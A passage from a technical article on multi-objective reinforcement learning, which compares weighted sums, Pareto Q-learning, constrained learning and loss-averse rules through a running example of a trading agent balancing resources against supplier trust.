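F = (1 − r) × own payoff + r × neighbours' average payoff

where r is the average reputation of its neighbours. If they all have a reputation of 0, the agent counts only its own payoff, and if they all have a reputation of 1, it counts only theirs. The agent learns from F by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q of the long-run value of each action in each state. The state here is the number of cooperators in the neighbourhood, including the agent. After each round, the agent updates the estimate for the action it took:

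new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (F + γ × best Q in the next state)

Zhao and colleagues set α, the speed of learning, to 0.1 and γ, the discount factor, to 0.9.

A short calculation gives the point at which cooperating scores better. Cooperating instead of defecting costs the agent b, and the agent gives this cost a weight of 1 − r. It raises each neighbour's average payoff by (1 + b)/4, which has a weight of r. Cooperation therefore pays when r × (1 + b)/4 is greater than (1 − r) × b, or

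r > 4b / (1 + 5b)

At b = 0.1, the neighbours' average reputation has to exceed 0.27. At b = 0.42 it has to exceed 0.54.

In the simulations, the population could reach full cooperation up to about b = 0.42, but a little above that level it switched abruptly to full defection. At b = 0.47, some runs with identical settings reached about 80% cooperation and others reached none, depending on the random starting positions. Changes in reputation reinforce themselves in this model. Each defection lowers a reputation, so the neighbours give less weight to others' payoffs and defect more. Clusters of cooperators can start the opposite process if they survive long enough to grow.

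The weight an agent gives to the payoffs around it depends on its neighbours' reputations, although the paper's introduction says it depends on the agent's own. An agent therefore gains nothing directly from a good reputation, which only leads its neighbours to give more weight to the payoffs around them. An agent surrounded by disreputable neighbours also hardly counts their losses, so the rule gives those neighbours little protection.

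Zhao and colleagues stress that reputation leaves the game's payoffs unchanged. It does, however, change the score the agents learn from, which is a weighted sum. In the running example, if the change in the supplier's trust stands in for the supplier's payoff, r is the weight on trust. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore switches the agent from squeezing to conceding, with the original three-way tie at 0.5.

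### Separate quantities that can run out

In the systems described so far, the agent receives a single reward after each step. *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (Hu, 2026) instead calculates separate rewards for physical wellbeing, or *livelihood*, and for two kinds of social standing. *Defensive belonging* comes from dominance and from protecting others, and *nurturing belonging* comes from helping others. Hu, the sole author, built the simulation to study psychology and did not check it against an experiment with people.

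The agent meets threats, possible allies, and opportunities to pursue a goal, and responds with a simple action such as fighting or fleeing. One action can raise one quantity and lower another. For example, if an agent with a livelihood of 60 and a defensive belonging of 50 fights a threat rated 80 on both, it loses 28 points of livelihood and gains 5 of defensive belonging under Hu's formulas.

Hu then multiplies each change by a weight that depends on the level after the change:

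| New level | Weight |
|---|---:|
| Below 10 | 1.8 |
| 10 to below 20 | 1.5 |
| 20 to below 50 | 1.2 |
| 50 to below 70 | 1.1 |
| 70 and above | 1.0 |

A fall from 80 to 75 therefore counts as −5, and a fall from 12 to 7 counts as −9. The episode ends if livelihood reaches 0 (death) or if the agent's main kind of belonging reaches 0 (exile). Either event adds a penalty of 20. In the running example, the supplier's departure when trust reaches 0 plays the same role.

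The steps in the table can make a better outcome score less. Raising a level from 2 to 9 earns 7 × 1.8 = 12.6, but raising it from 2 to 10 earns 8 × 1.5 = 12. A smooth curve would avoid this.

Suppose the trading agent has 80 units of resources and adds the two weighted changes. If trust is also at 80, the squeeze, the fair deal and the concession each score 2, as before. If trust is at 15, the squeeze scores 8 − 10.8 = −2.8, the fair deal 2.5 and the concession 3.6. The agent would therefore repair trust when it is low, but once trust is above 70, the weights return to 1 and the gains cancel the losses again.

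The addition is an assumption made for this example. Hu's agent has a separate network for each possible action, and each network predicts one reward. Hu doesn't say how livelihood and belonging are combined in that prediction. So the model keeps the quantities separate when it calculates consequences, but the agent compares actions using a single number for each action.

In the simulations, agents with the same basic design behaved in clearly different ways. Hu ran 200 simulations per condition, with threats rated 20–40 in the mild version and 80–100 in the severe one. Agents that learned from defensive belonging never gave up in the mild version, but in the severe one they showed what Hu classes as learned helplessness 15.2% of the time. Agents that learned from nurturing belonging never did, and relied mainly on friendliness in both versions. Hu interprets this as resembling human responses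 to childhood adversity. For the design of trading agents, it suggests at most that the choice of social quantity can matter as much as its weight.

### Which placements let a gain cancel a loss

| Where trust sits | Systems | What the agent's score contains | What happens to a loss of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward | LR2 | Own payoff, scaled by reputation | A larger payoff can cancel it |
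| In what the agent observes or remembers | COOPER, Emergent Trust Learning, the aid organisation | Own payoff or the organisation's goals | It counts only if it affects later rewards |
| In a dial | Reputation-modulated Q-learning | Own payoff and others' payoffs | It changes the rate at which gains cancel others' losses |

Hu's model belongs with LR2 once something combines its separate rewards, and before that point nothing cancels.

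An agent that only observes trust may have no reason to protect it beyond its usefulness. Seeing the trust level may even help the agent exploit the supplier more efficiently, as the resource-only agent did earlier by squeezing whenever trust reached 7. If a new supplier started at 7, an agent that could see this could squeeze at once and keep the supplier, while an agent that couldn't would have to guess the level.

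Rewarding trust without showing it to the agent causes a different problem. Suppose the company adds a penalty for losing a supplier. Squeezing a supplier triggers the penalty when trust is at 6 or below, but not when it is at 7. The penalty seems random to an agent that sees neither the trust level nor the past deals. The agent can learn how risky squeezing is on average, but it can't tell which supplier is about to leave.

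A company that wants to protect trust for its own sake therefore needs to include it in both places, so that the agent can foresee damage to trust and has a reason to avoid it even when no future income is at stake. If the company also wants to know what the agent gave up for each gain, the reward needs a separate entry for trust.

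## Learning with vector rewards

Once the reward has a separate entry for trust, the agent must estimate two numbers for each action instead of one. The learning rule changes only in the step where the agent picks the best next action.

### Updating a value vector

Q-learning, which Zhao and colleagues used in their reputation model, keeps one estimate for each action in each state. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, describe a version for several rewards, in which each estimate is a list and the agent updates every entry separately:

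new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the vector reward and s′ the next state, while a′ is the action the agent considers best in s′. α and γ are as before.

Suppose the supplier's trust is 5 and the agent makes a fair deal. The reward is (1, 1) and trust rises to 6. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.9, let the old estimate for the fair deal be (1, 1), and let the estimates at trust 6 equal the original figures for each deal. If the agent considers another fair deal best at trust 6, the new estimate for resources is 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 1 − 1) = 1.09, and the estimate for trust is the same. Other choices of a′ give different results:

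| Action considered best at trust 6 | New estimate for the fair deal at trust 5 |
|---|---|
| Fair deal (1, 1) | (1.09, 1.09) |
| Squeeze (8, −6) | (1.72, 0.46) |
| Concede (−6, 8) | (0.46, 1.72) |

The agent had the same experience in all three rows. If the estimates were single numbers, the best action would be the one with the highest estimate, but none of these three lists is the highest. The agent can't finish the update until somebody gives it a rule for comparing the lists. For example, with weights of 0.7 on resources and 0.3 on trust, it would use the squeeze.

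The estimates then depend on the rule. The figures (1.72, 0.46) are estimates of what a fair deal leads to if the agent squeezes afterwards. If the company later swaps the weights, the agent would concede afterwards instead, so those estimates would be out of date. An agent that has to adapt over many exchanges therefore needs to learn about several policies in advance.

### Training for many sets of weights

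The direct solution is to train a separate policy for each of several sets of weights and collect the results. The computation required increases with the number of runs.

Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the separate runs by feeding the weights into the policy as an extra input. Their example is a navigation program that weighs travel time, cost and environmental damage, and would normally need retraining whenever its user's priorities changed. During training, the agent stores each experience several times, scored with different random weights. It could store one squeeze as 3.8 under weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and as −2.5 under weights of 0.25 and 0.75.

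Friedman and Fontaine tested the method on a simulated particle that had to reach a target quickly or with little fuel. A single trained policy came close to the best solution for most weightings of speed and fuel. With all the weight on fuel, the particle should have stayed still, but it kept accelerating slightly and never reached the target.

### Learning the whole set

Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé introduced, uses no weights. For each action in each state, it keeps a set of vectors, one for each worthwhile way of continuing. After every step, the agent does the following:

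1. It updates its average of the immediate reward for the action it took.
2. In the new state, it gathers the vectors of all available actions.
3. It deletes every vector that another one dominates.
4. It stores the remaining vectors as the possible futures of the action it took.

To get the possible totals for an action, the agent multiplies each stored future by γ and adds the average immediate reward.

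An ordinary update moves an old estimate towards a new one, but when each estimate is a set of vectors, it is unclear which old vector should move towards which new one. The sets also change during learning, as the agent discovers new options and finds that others are worse than it thought. If the immediate reward and the futures are stored separately, the agent can replace the whole set of futures without matching old vectors to new ones.

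Take two exchanges with one supplier, starting at a trust of 5 and without discounting. In the second exchange, if the supplier is still there, the agent keeps squeeze, fair deal and concede, and deletes no deal because the fair deal dominates it. If the agent squeezed first, the supplier has left and the only possible future is (0, 0). The totals are then:

| First deal | Possible totals over both exchanges |
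|---|---|
| Squeeze | (8, −6) |
| Fair deal | (9, −5), (2, 2), (−5, 9) |
| Concede | (2, 2), (−5, 9), (−12, 16) |
| No deal | (8, −6), (1, 1), (−6, 8) |

The agent now compares all of these totals. The total (9, −5) dominates (8, −6), so squeezing at once is never worthwhile, whatever the company's priorities. Likewise, (2, 2) dominates (1, 1), and (−5, 9) dominates (−6, 8), which leaves four totals.

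If an action can lead to several different states, the agent counts how often each one follows and combines their sets in proportion.

While learning, the agent also needs a way to choose which actions to explore. Van Moffaert and Nowé tried three. One counts the non-dominated vectors an action offers. Another measures the *hypervolume* of the action's set of vectors, which is the area or volume of outcomes that the set dominates, down to a chosen reference point. Both reduce the set to a single score, and in a test with random outcomes they steered the agent so strongly towards some actions that it stopped updating others. The third method, which treats every action with a non-dominated vector as equally good, worked slightly better in the end.

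### What the person choosing sees

After training, the company gets a menu of outcomes. For the two exchanges it would look like this, with the last two columns added for convenience:

| Resources | Trust | Trust level afterwards | Deals |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| +9 | −5 | 0, supplier gone | Fair deal, then squeeze |
| +2 | +2 | 7 | Two fair deals, or concede, then squeeze |
| −5 | +9 | 14 | One fair deal and one concession, in either order |
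| −12 | +16 | 21 | Two concessions |

The manager can decide whether 7 more units of resources are worth losing the supplier without putting a general value on a unit of trust. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (2021) argues that designers who set weights beforehand are guessing at their effect. For example, doubling the reward for a power plant's output may not double the output.

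Once the manager has picked a row, the agent has to stick to it. In Van Moffaert and Nowé's method, the agent subtracts each reward it receives from the target, then chooses an action that can still reach what remains. If the target is (9, −5), the agent can reach it only by starting with the fair deal. It deals fairly and receives (1, 1), which leaves (8, −6), and it can get that only from a squeeze. With discounting, the agent would also divide what remains by γ. If the agent instead picked any non-dominated action at each step, it could switch between plans halfway, and its total might then be worse than any row on the menu.

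The second row has two plans behind it, and the totals alone don't reveal which one the agent will follow.

### An option that no weights select

Training on many weights and learning the whole set can give different menus, even with unlimited computation. Suppose the fair deal is worth only (+0.5, +0.5) and the other deals stay the same. For a single exchange, it is still Pareto-optimal, since a squeeze brings less trust, a concession brings fewer resources, and no deal brings less of both. Now give resources a weight of w and trust a weight of 1 − w:

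| Deal | Weighted sum | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Squeeze | 14w − 6 | −1.8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Fair deal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Concede | 8 − 14w | 3.8 | 1 | −1.8 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for squeeze and concede always add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. The fair deal scores 0.5, so it loses whatever weights we try.

On a graph with resources on one axis and trust on the other, a straight line from squeeze to concede passes through the original fair deal at (1, 1). A weighted sum can select only options on the outer edge of the *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains all the options. The original fair deal lay on that edge, so it could tie with the other two deals but never beat both. The lowered fair deal lies just inside the edge, so no weighted sum can select it.

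A defender of weighted sums can reply that the agent shouldn't want the lowered fair deal anyway, because tossing a coin between squeezing and conceding averages (+1, +1), which is better for both resources and trust. Van Moffaert and Nowé call this a *mixture policy* and explain that mixtures can reach every point on the line between two policies.

They also describe a case in which mixing is a bad idea. Suppose doctors have one treatment that works well but has severe side effects, and another that is mild but does little. Choosing between them at random might look good on average across patients and still be unacceptable for each patient. The coin toss has the same problem if every exchange is with a new supplier. Half of the suppliers end at a trust of −1 and leave, and the other half end at 13. No supplier ends at the average, and the high trust of the second half does nothing for those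 who left after the first squeeze.

With one irreplaceable supplier, the coin toss can do worse even on average. Over ten exchanges it yields about (+4.9, +4.9), while ten of the lowered fair deals yield (+5, +5). The supplier leaves in about 64% of runs, and the agent then loses any remaining deals. In half of all runs, the supplier leaves right after the first exchange.

The defender's argument is strongest if the company alternates concessions and squeezes in a fixed order instead of flipping a coin. As shown earlier, this yields (+10, +10) over ten exchanges without losing the supplier. The plan is better than lowered fair dealing for a company that cares only about totals, but a company that thinks every exchange should be acceptable would reject it.

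### The utility of an average and the average utility

These disagreements are about when to apply the rule that turns resources and trust into a single utility. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish three possibilities:

- The *utility of the average outcome* averages resources and trust over many runs and then applies the rule. The technical name is scalarised expected returns, or SER.
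- The *average of the utilities* applies the rule to the totals of each run and then averages the results. The technical name is expected scalarised returns, or ESR.
- The *sum of utilities per step* applies the rule to every exchange and adds up the results over time.

With a weighted sum, the three always favour the same policy, because it makes no difference whether one adds or averages first. With other rules they can disagree. Take the rule that an outcome is worth its resources or its trust, whichever is lower, and apply it to two exchanges with one supplier and the lowered fair deal:

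| Plan | Utility of the average | Average of the utilities | Sum per exchange |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two fair deals | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Concede, then squeeze | 2 | 2 | −12 |
| Coin toss each time | 1.5 | −5.5 | −9 |

The coin toss ends at (8, −6) half the time, at (2, 2) a quarter of the time and at (−12, 16) a quarter of the time. The average outcome is (1.5, 1.5), which has a utility of 1.5. The utilities of the three outcomes are −6, 2 and −12, and their average, weighted by probability, is −5.5. The coin toss beats two fair deals on the utility of the average but does much worse on the average of the utilities. Conceding and then squeezing ranks first on both measures but last when the rule is applied to each exchange separately.

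*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* has a more extreme example, in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives but has a utility of zero in every episode.

The right calculation depends on who bears the result. Mertens and colleagues use the average outcome for a company that processes many videos a day and cares about its average power use and speed. A patient who will have a treatment only once should use the average of the utilities. The per-step version suits a car that might hit things, because many light bumps don't add up to one serious crash.

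They also argue that one problem can need all three. Their example is scheduling three employees who handle toxic substances. A large dose in one day is dangerous, and so are a high total over a month and years of low exposure. In their simplified version, the three calculations led to different schedules, and they know of no established method that optimises for all three at once. Suppliers' trust may be similar. Squeezing a supplier very hard once can end the relationship, squeezing it a little many times can wear the relationship down, and the average treatment of all suppliers shapes the company's reputation.

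When outcomes are random, Pareto Q-learning's vectors are averages, so a manager who cares about each supplier would also need to see the spread of outcomes.

### A test on two small worlds

The submarine game Deep Sea Treasure has many options like the lowered fair deal. The player loses a point for every move, and more distant treasures are worth more. The game has ten treasures and ten Pareto-optimal routes, and most of the routes are inside the convex hull. When Van Moffaert and Nowé trained agents with ten sets of linear weights, the agents settled on only two routes. One reached a treasure worth 1 in a single move, and the other reached one worth 124 in 19 moves.

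Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, repeated the comparison with newer standard software and a concave version of the game. They trained with each of 11 sets of weights for 400,000 steps and averaged the results over ten random starts. Besides weighted sums, they tested *Chebyshev scalarisation*, which measures how far each action falls short of the best value seen so far for each objective and picks the action whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In a single exchange with equal weights, this rule would pick the lowered fair deal.

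| Method | Optimal routes found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weighted sums | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| All ten routes | 10 | 801.84 |

Weighted sums missed eight of the ten routes but fell only 3% short on hypervolume, because the two extreme routes cover most of the area. Hypervolume alone would therefore make the methods look nearly equal. Pareto Q-learning also converged sooner, after about 60,000 steps compared with 150,000 for the others.

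Chebyshev scalarisation should have been able to find more than three routes. Shah and Jeewa saw both weight-based methods discover routes during training and then lose them. One possible reason is that Q-learning relies on the value of a whole run being the sum of its parts. Chebyshev scores don't add up this way, so, as Van Moffaert and Nowé point out, the method isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy.

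In the other test, an agent collected three kinds of objects in a building with four rooms. Pareto Q-learning could not run there because it stores a set of vectors for each combination of state and action, and there were too many combinations. With 64 sets of weights, weighted sums found 14 solutions and Chebyshev scalarisation found 11, according to the paper's text. The paper's table gives 12 and 9. Weighted sums also had the larger hypervolume, 71.38 compared with 49.

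Shah and Jeewa conclude that researchers should move towards methods that learn the whole set in one run. Their evidence supports this for small problems where many good options lie inside the convex hull. But Pareto Q-learning ran in only one world, which they had picked because weighted sums were known to do poorly there. In the larger world, it failed before they could compare it with other methods.

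### Larger problems

Most recent progress on larger problems comes from methods that use weights. In *MO-Playground*, Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) trained a network that takes a set of weights and outputs a complete policy for a robot. They ran thousands of simulations at once on a graphics processor and tried many weights in parallel. On five standard tasks, their method reached the same quality 26 to 271 times faster than an earlier method on ordinary processors. It was up to 19 times faster than AMOR, another method that uses graphics processors, but AMOR was faster on the simplest task.

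They then trained a simulated humanoid robot on six objectives, including smoothness, energy use and arm swinging, in about 2 hours and 11 minutes. AMOR's reported training time was five days for seven objectives, but on a different robot and task. Surprisingly, policies that swung the arms walked faster and used energy more efficiently than policies that kept them rigid. A designer who had fixed the weights in advance might never have seen both kinds of walking.

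The method still uses a weighted sum of the objectives, so it can't find options inside the convex hull, as Janwani and colleagues acknowledge. With the lowered fair deal, it would quickly produce a set of squeezes and concessions but leave out the fair deal.

Other researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. Ropke (2026) uses decomposition, which splits the search for the Pareto front into single-objective problems that established methods can solve. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) looks for the largest gaps in the front found so far and fine-tunes the policies next to them.

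### What it costs

The number of possible weight combinations grows quickly as objectives are added. At steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 286 for four and 3,003 for six. Training a separate policy for each soon becomes impractical, so Janwani and colleagues use one network for all of them.

Pareto Q-learning avoids the grid of weights, but its sets can grow very large. With the original fair deal, one supplier, ten exchanges and no discounting, there are only 13 Pareto-optimal totals, because many sequences of deals end with the same two numbers. With γ at 0.9, the order of the deals also affects the totals. The supplier is still there for the tenth exchange in 25,152 sequences. These all have the same discounted sum of resources and trust but split it differently, so none dominates another, and the menu has at least 25,152 rows. Most of them differ too little to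 matter. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* notes that the front is often extremely large, so the usual goal is to approximate it well.

An extra dimension also makes it harder to rule options out. In the original table, the fair deal dominates the option of making no deal. If the company adds a column for staff time, and every deal takes an hour, making no deal scores best in that column and is no longer dominated. With enough columns, almost every option is best in at least one, and the manager has to choose from nearly everything the agent could do.

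In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert favour using several objectives but raise two further problems. Someone still has to put the objectives on comparable scales, or one may dominate the agent's choices. And because the number of ways to balance objectives grows exponentially, they aren't sure that separate objectives make an agent's behaviour easier to predict.

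## Rules for deciding when resources and trust conflict

A manager can pick one row from a menu of outcomes, but an agent that trades with hundreds of suppliers has to make most choices without asking anyone. It needs a rule that picks one option from a list, based on each option's change in resources (r) and in trust (t). The common rules give different answers even for the four options in the running example.

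### Weights and strict priorities

With a weight of w on resources, the weighted sum is w × r + (1 − w) × t. The squeeze scores highest at w = 0.6, with 2.4, and the concession scores highest at w = 0.4. At w = 0.5, all three options tie, as described earlier. A designer who can't decide whether resources deserve 45% or 55% of the weight therefore hasn't decided whether to concede to every supplier, which the lower weight favors, or squeeze every supplier, which the higher weight favors.

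Under a *lexicographic* rule with trust first, the agent compares r only when options tie on t, so it concedes. It would still concede if that meant giving up 600 units of resources instead of 6. With resources first, it squeezes no matter how much trust it loses.

### Floors

A company that puts trust first may only want to avoid damaging it. It can set a floor, f, and use a *thresholded lexicographic* rule, under which the agent first maximises min(t, f), the lower of t and f, and then maximises r. Trust above the floor earns no extra credit.

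With the floor at 0, the agent follows the instruction "trust must not fall, then maximise resources". The squeeze scores −6 on the first test and the other three options score 0. Of those three, the fair deal brings the most resources, so the agent picks it. If the company raises the floor to +2, only the concession reaches it, so the agent picks the concession and gives up 6 units of resources.

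The change is abrupt. Any floor above −6 and up to +1 leads to the fair deal, and any floor above +1 and up to +8 leads to the concession. The company therefore loses 7 units per exchange when the floor rises from +1 to +1.01. A designer should try several floors before settling on one, because the floor's value alone doesn't reveal such a jump.

If the floor is +10, which no option reaches, the agent still concedes, because conceding comes closest. A strict constraint would remove every option below the floor, leaving none, so the agent would need a fallback. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) propose a controller that first enforces non-negotiable limits, then chooses between learned policies based on the context, and has a safe fallback. They report no experiments with it.

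A floor on the change in trust forbids every squeeze, but a floor on the level of trust can allow some. For example, a rule that the supplier's trust must stay at 1 or above keeps the supplier from leaving but still permits the earlier plan that earned 24 in ten exchanges, because each of that plan's two squeezes leaves trust at exactly 1.

### Turning a priority into a weight

When training software accepts only one reward, a designer can try to enforce a priority by giving the more important goal a large enough weight. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for finding the smallest weight that works. In its example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking the path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hurt another agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer.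 The agent's own reward is −1 per step and +20 for arriving. Its ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for using the bin.

They first computed every policy that is best for some pair of weights, keeping the weight on the agent's own reward at 1:

| Policy | Own reward | Ethical reward | Ethical weights for which it is best |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Throw the rubbish regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | 0 to 5.2 |
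| Avoid hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

Comparing the most ethical policy with the next most ethical gives the smallest sufficient weight. Using the bin scores higher when 0.59 + 0.24w is greater than 1.43 + 0.12w, so w must be greater than 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists for every finite problem in which fully ethical behaviour is possible.

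For the trading agent, the answer depends on what the ethical reward counts. If it counts changes in trust, any weight w above 1 makes the agent concede. If it counts breaches, with −1 for a deal that lowers trust and 0 for any other deal, the squeeze scores 8 − w and the fair deal scores 1, so any weight above 7 makes the agent deal fairly. An important advantage of counting breaches is that the agent can't offset a breach with a concession, as it can offset lost trust, because no deal scores above 0.

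However, the weight has to increase as the gain from a squeeze increases. If a squeeze is worth 20 units, a penalty of 7 no longer deters the agent, and the designer would need one above 19. A rule that removes squeezes from the agent's options doesn't need this adjustment.

### Learning the price of trust

In long tasks, nobody may know in advance which actions will lower trust or by how much, and a learner has to find the right weight as it goes. *Constrained reinforcement learning* states the goal as a limit on an average:

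maximise average r, subject to average t ≥ f

The usual method introduces a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ (lambda), which is zero or more and acts as a price for trust in units of resources. It combines the goal and the limit in one expression:

L = average r + λ × (average t − f)

The learner then alternates between two steps:

1. It holds λ fixed and improves its policy using the single reward r + λt.
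2. It compares average trust with the floor and sets the new λ to λ − η × (average t − f), or to 0 if that would be negative. Here η (eta) is a small step size.

The designer chooses a minimum level of trust, and the learner finds how much weight to give trust. If trust is below the minimum, the weight rises and the next policy protects trust more. If trust is above the minimum, the weight falls.

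Suppose every exchange is with a new supplier whose trust starts at 5, the floor is 0, and the agent updates λ after each exchange with η = 0.1. At first λ is 0 and the agent squeezes. Trust changes by −6, so λ rises to 0.6. The squeeze now scores 8 − 3.6 = 4.4, which is still the highest score, so the agent squeezes again and λ rises to 1.2. With λ at 1.2, the concession scores 3.6, the fair deal 2.2 and the squeeze 0.8. The agent concedes, trust changes by +8, and λ falls to 0.4.

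The weight on trust never settles and keeps moving around 1. The squeeze is best when the weight is below 1, and the concession is best when it is above 1. If the agent breaks ties in favour of squeezing, it soon repeats a cycle of four squeezes and three concessions. Over those seven exchanges it gains 14 units of resources, an average of 2 per exchange, and the changes in trust add up to zero.

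No policy that respects the limit can earn more than 2 per exchange, because r + t never exceeds 2 for any option. A gentler way to earn 2 is to squeeze one supplier in seven and deal fairly with the other six, which averages (8 + 6)/7 = 2 for resources and (−6 + 6)/7 = 0 for trust. Dealing fairly with everyone earns only 1 per exchange.

The rule "trust must not fall" therefore leads to fair dealing when it applies to each deal, but to squeezing when it applies to the average. The squeezed supplier's trust falls from 5 to −1, and that supplier leaves for good. The other six rise to 6, so the average across all seven is still 5. In the single reward, a gain in money cancelled a loss of trust. Here, the six suppliers' gains in trust cancel the seventh's loss, although the seventh gets nothing from them.

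The average also doesn't show how many suppliers the agent mistreats. One schedule loses one supplier in seven and the other loses four in seven, but both meet the floor exactly and earn 2. Nothing in the constraint favours the schedule that loses fewer suppliers, so a learner that changes its policy gradually might end up with either schedule or a mixture of the two.

Limits on averages have the practical advantage of avoiding the abrupt jump between floors. Raising the average floor from 0 to +2 lowers the best average income from 2 to 0, which the agent can achieve with one concession for every six fair deals. If the same floor applied to every deal, the agent would lose 6 each time. The company can also use the multiplier to see how much income it gives up by raising the average floor. A value of about 1 means that raising the floor by one unit of trust lowers average income by about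 one unit of resources.

But if the company keeps that value and trains a new agent on r + 1 × t, the agent could squeeze everyone, because the three deals tie at λ = 1. To respect the limit, the company has to keep the mixture of actions that the learner found, or keep adjusting λ.

### A floor for each supplier

The obvious remedy is a separate limit for each supplier, with a separate multiplier. One supplier's gains then can't pay for another's losses. If each supplier trades only once, this brings back the fair deal. If suppliers trade repeatedly, the limit on each supplier's total leaves another way to squeeze:

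| The floor of 0 applies to | Best conduct over seven exchanges | Resources per exchange | Suppliers lost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The average over seven new suppliers | Squeeze one, deal fairly with six | 2 | 1 |
| One supplier's total over seven exchanges | Two fair deals, a squeeze, four fair deals | 2 | 0 |
| Every exchange | Deal fairly every time | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, trust rises from 5 to 7, drops to 1 and climbs back to 5. The supplier stays, but the agent has squeezed it once. That is acceptable if the company thinks six fair deals with a supplier can make up for squeezing it once. Many people would object less to this than to squeezing a stranger, but the supplier might still prefer the last row.

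Separate multipliers also require data on each supplier. A company with 700 suppliers would have to learn 700 multipliers, and an agent that trades with a supplier twice a year gets only two observations a year for that supplier's multiplier. The company can avoid this by counting trust-lowering deals and requiring their average number to be zero. A single multiplier then covers every supplier, because treating one supplier well doesn't reduce the count for another. That multiplier must still exceed 7.

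A zero limit may be impractical when trust measurements are noisy, since an honest agent will sometimes appear to breach it. If the company allows breaches in 1% of exchanges, the agent can squeeze one supplier in a hundred and earn 1.07 on average. The company would then need to check which suppliers those are, because an agent that looks for the breaches with the fewest consequences may keep choosing suppliers who rarely complain.

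### Rules that count losses more than gains

Other rules don't need a floor specific to trust. The *worst-dimension* rule, or maximin, scores each option by r or t, whichever is lower. The fair deal scores 1, no deal scores 0, and the squeeze and the concession each score −6. The agent would pick the fair deal whatever units the designer used for trust, because only the fair deal improves both dimensions.

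The rule depends only on the worst figure. A deal worth (+50, +1) would tie with the fair deal, and making no deal would beat accepting an offer of (+1,000, −0.1). The problem grows with more dimensions, because almost any action makes something slightly worse.

Counting losses double is a milder rule and, as shown earlier, also leads to the fair deal. Any factor above 1 would do the same here, because the three deals tie when losses and gains count equally.

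Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, proposed a smooth version called SFELLA, short for "split-function exp-log loss aversion". It transforms each dimension separately and adds the results:

- f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0
- f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x is 0 or below

The logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as gains grow. The exponential term makes the penalty grow faster than the loss itself. A loss of 1 counts as −1.7, a loss of 3 as −19 and a loss of 6 as −402. The fair deal scores 2 × ln 2 = 1.39, no deal scores 0, and the squeeze and the concession score about −400 each, so the agent chooses the fair deal.

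With these units, the formula effectively bans squeezing, because the gain in resources would have to exceed 10¹⁷⁴ to outweigh a loss of 6 in trust. If the designer first divides every figure by 10, a gain of about 13 in the original units is enough to make a squeeze better than no deal. The choice of scale therefore affects the trade-off between resources and trust, as the weights do in a weighted sum. Smith and colleagues suggest that a person could set a scaling factor for each objective, the agent could learn it, or another algorithm could calculate it. They left the factors at 1 in their experiments.

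They developed SFELLA partly in response to an older formula, MORE, which scores each dimension as −e^(−x). Its losses grow in the same way, but its score for gains has a ceiling of 0, so large gains barely count. The difference becomes visible if the trading agent gets a fifth option, a large order worth (+30, −1):

| Rule | Choice from the original four | Choice with the large order |
|---|---|---|
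| Weighted sum, 0.6 on resources | Squeeze | Large order |
| Weighted sum, 0.4 on resources | Concede | Large order |
| Trust first | Concede | Concede |
| Floor of 0 on each deal | Fair deal | Fair deal |
| Floor of +2 on each deal | Concede | Concede |
| Worst dimension | Fair deal | Fair deal |
| Losses count double | Fair deal | Large order |
| MORE | Fair deal | Fair deal |
| SFELLA | Fair deal | Large order |

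Five of the rules choose the fair deal in the original table, but they can disagree about other options, such as the large order. Under SFELLA, the large order scores 3.43 − 1.72 = 1.71, which beats the fair deal. Under MORE, it scores −2.72, which is worse than making no deal (−2). A designer who tested these rules only on the original four options would miss this disagreement.

### How SFELLA performed

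Smith and colleagues tested their functions on four small grid puzzles. In each, the agent received one reward for completing a task and another for avoiding side effects, and the researchers scored its overall performance separately. In the two bottle puzzles, the agent carries bottles from one end of a corridor to the other and sometimes drops one when it carries two. The agent can pick up a dropped bottle in one version, but the bottle breaks in the other. In the Sokoban puzzle, a box blocks the way, and pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible. The Doors puzzle has a short route through doors that the agent should close behind it.

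The comparison was with a thresholded rule that puts the side-effect objective first. The 2021 paper's main result was that SFELLA learned faster on the breakable bottles. The same researchers' later figures, which average the performance scores over the whole of training and 100 repetitions, are more mixed:

| Puzzle | SFELLA | Thresholded rule | Plain sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
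| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

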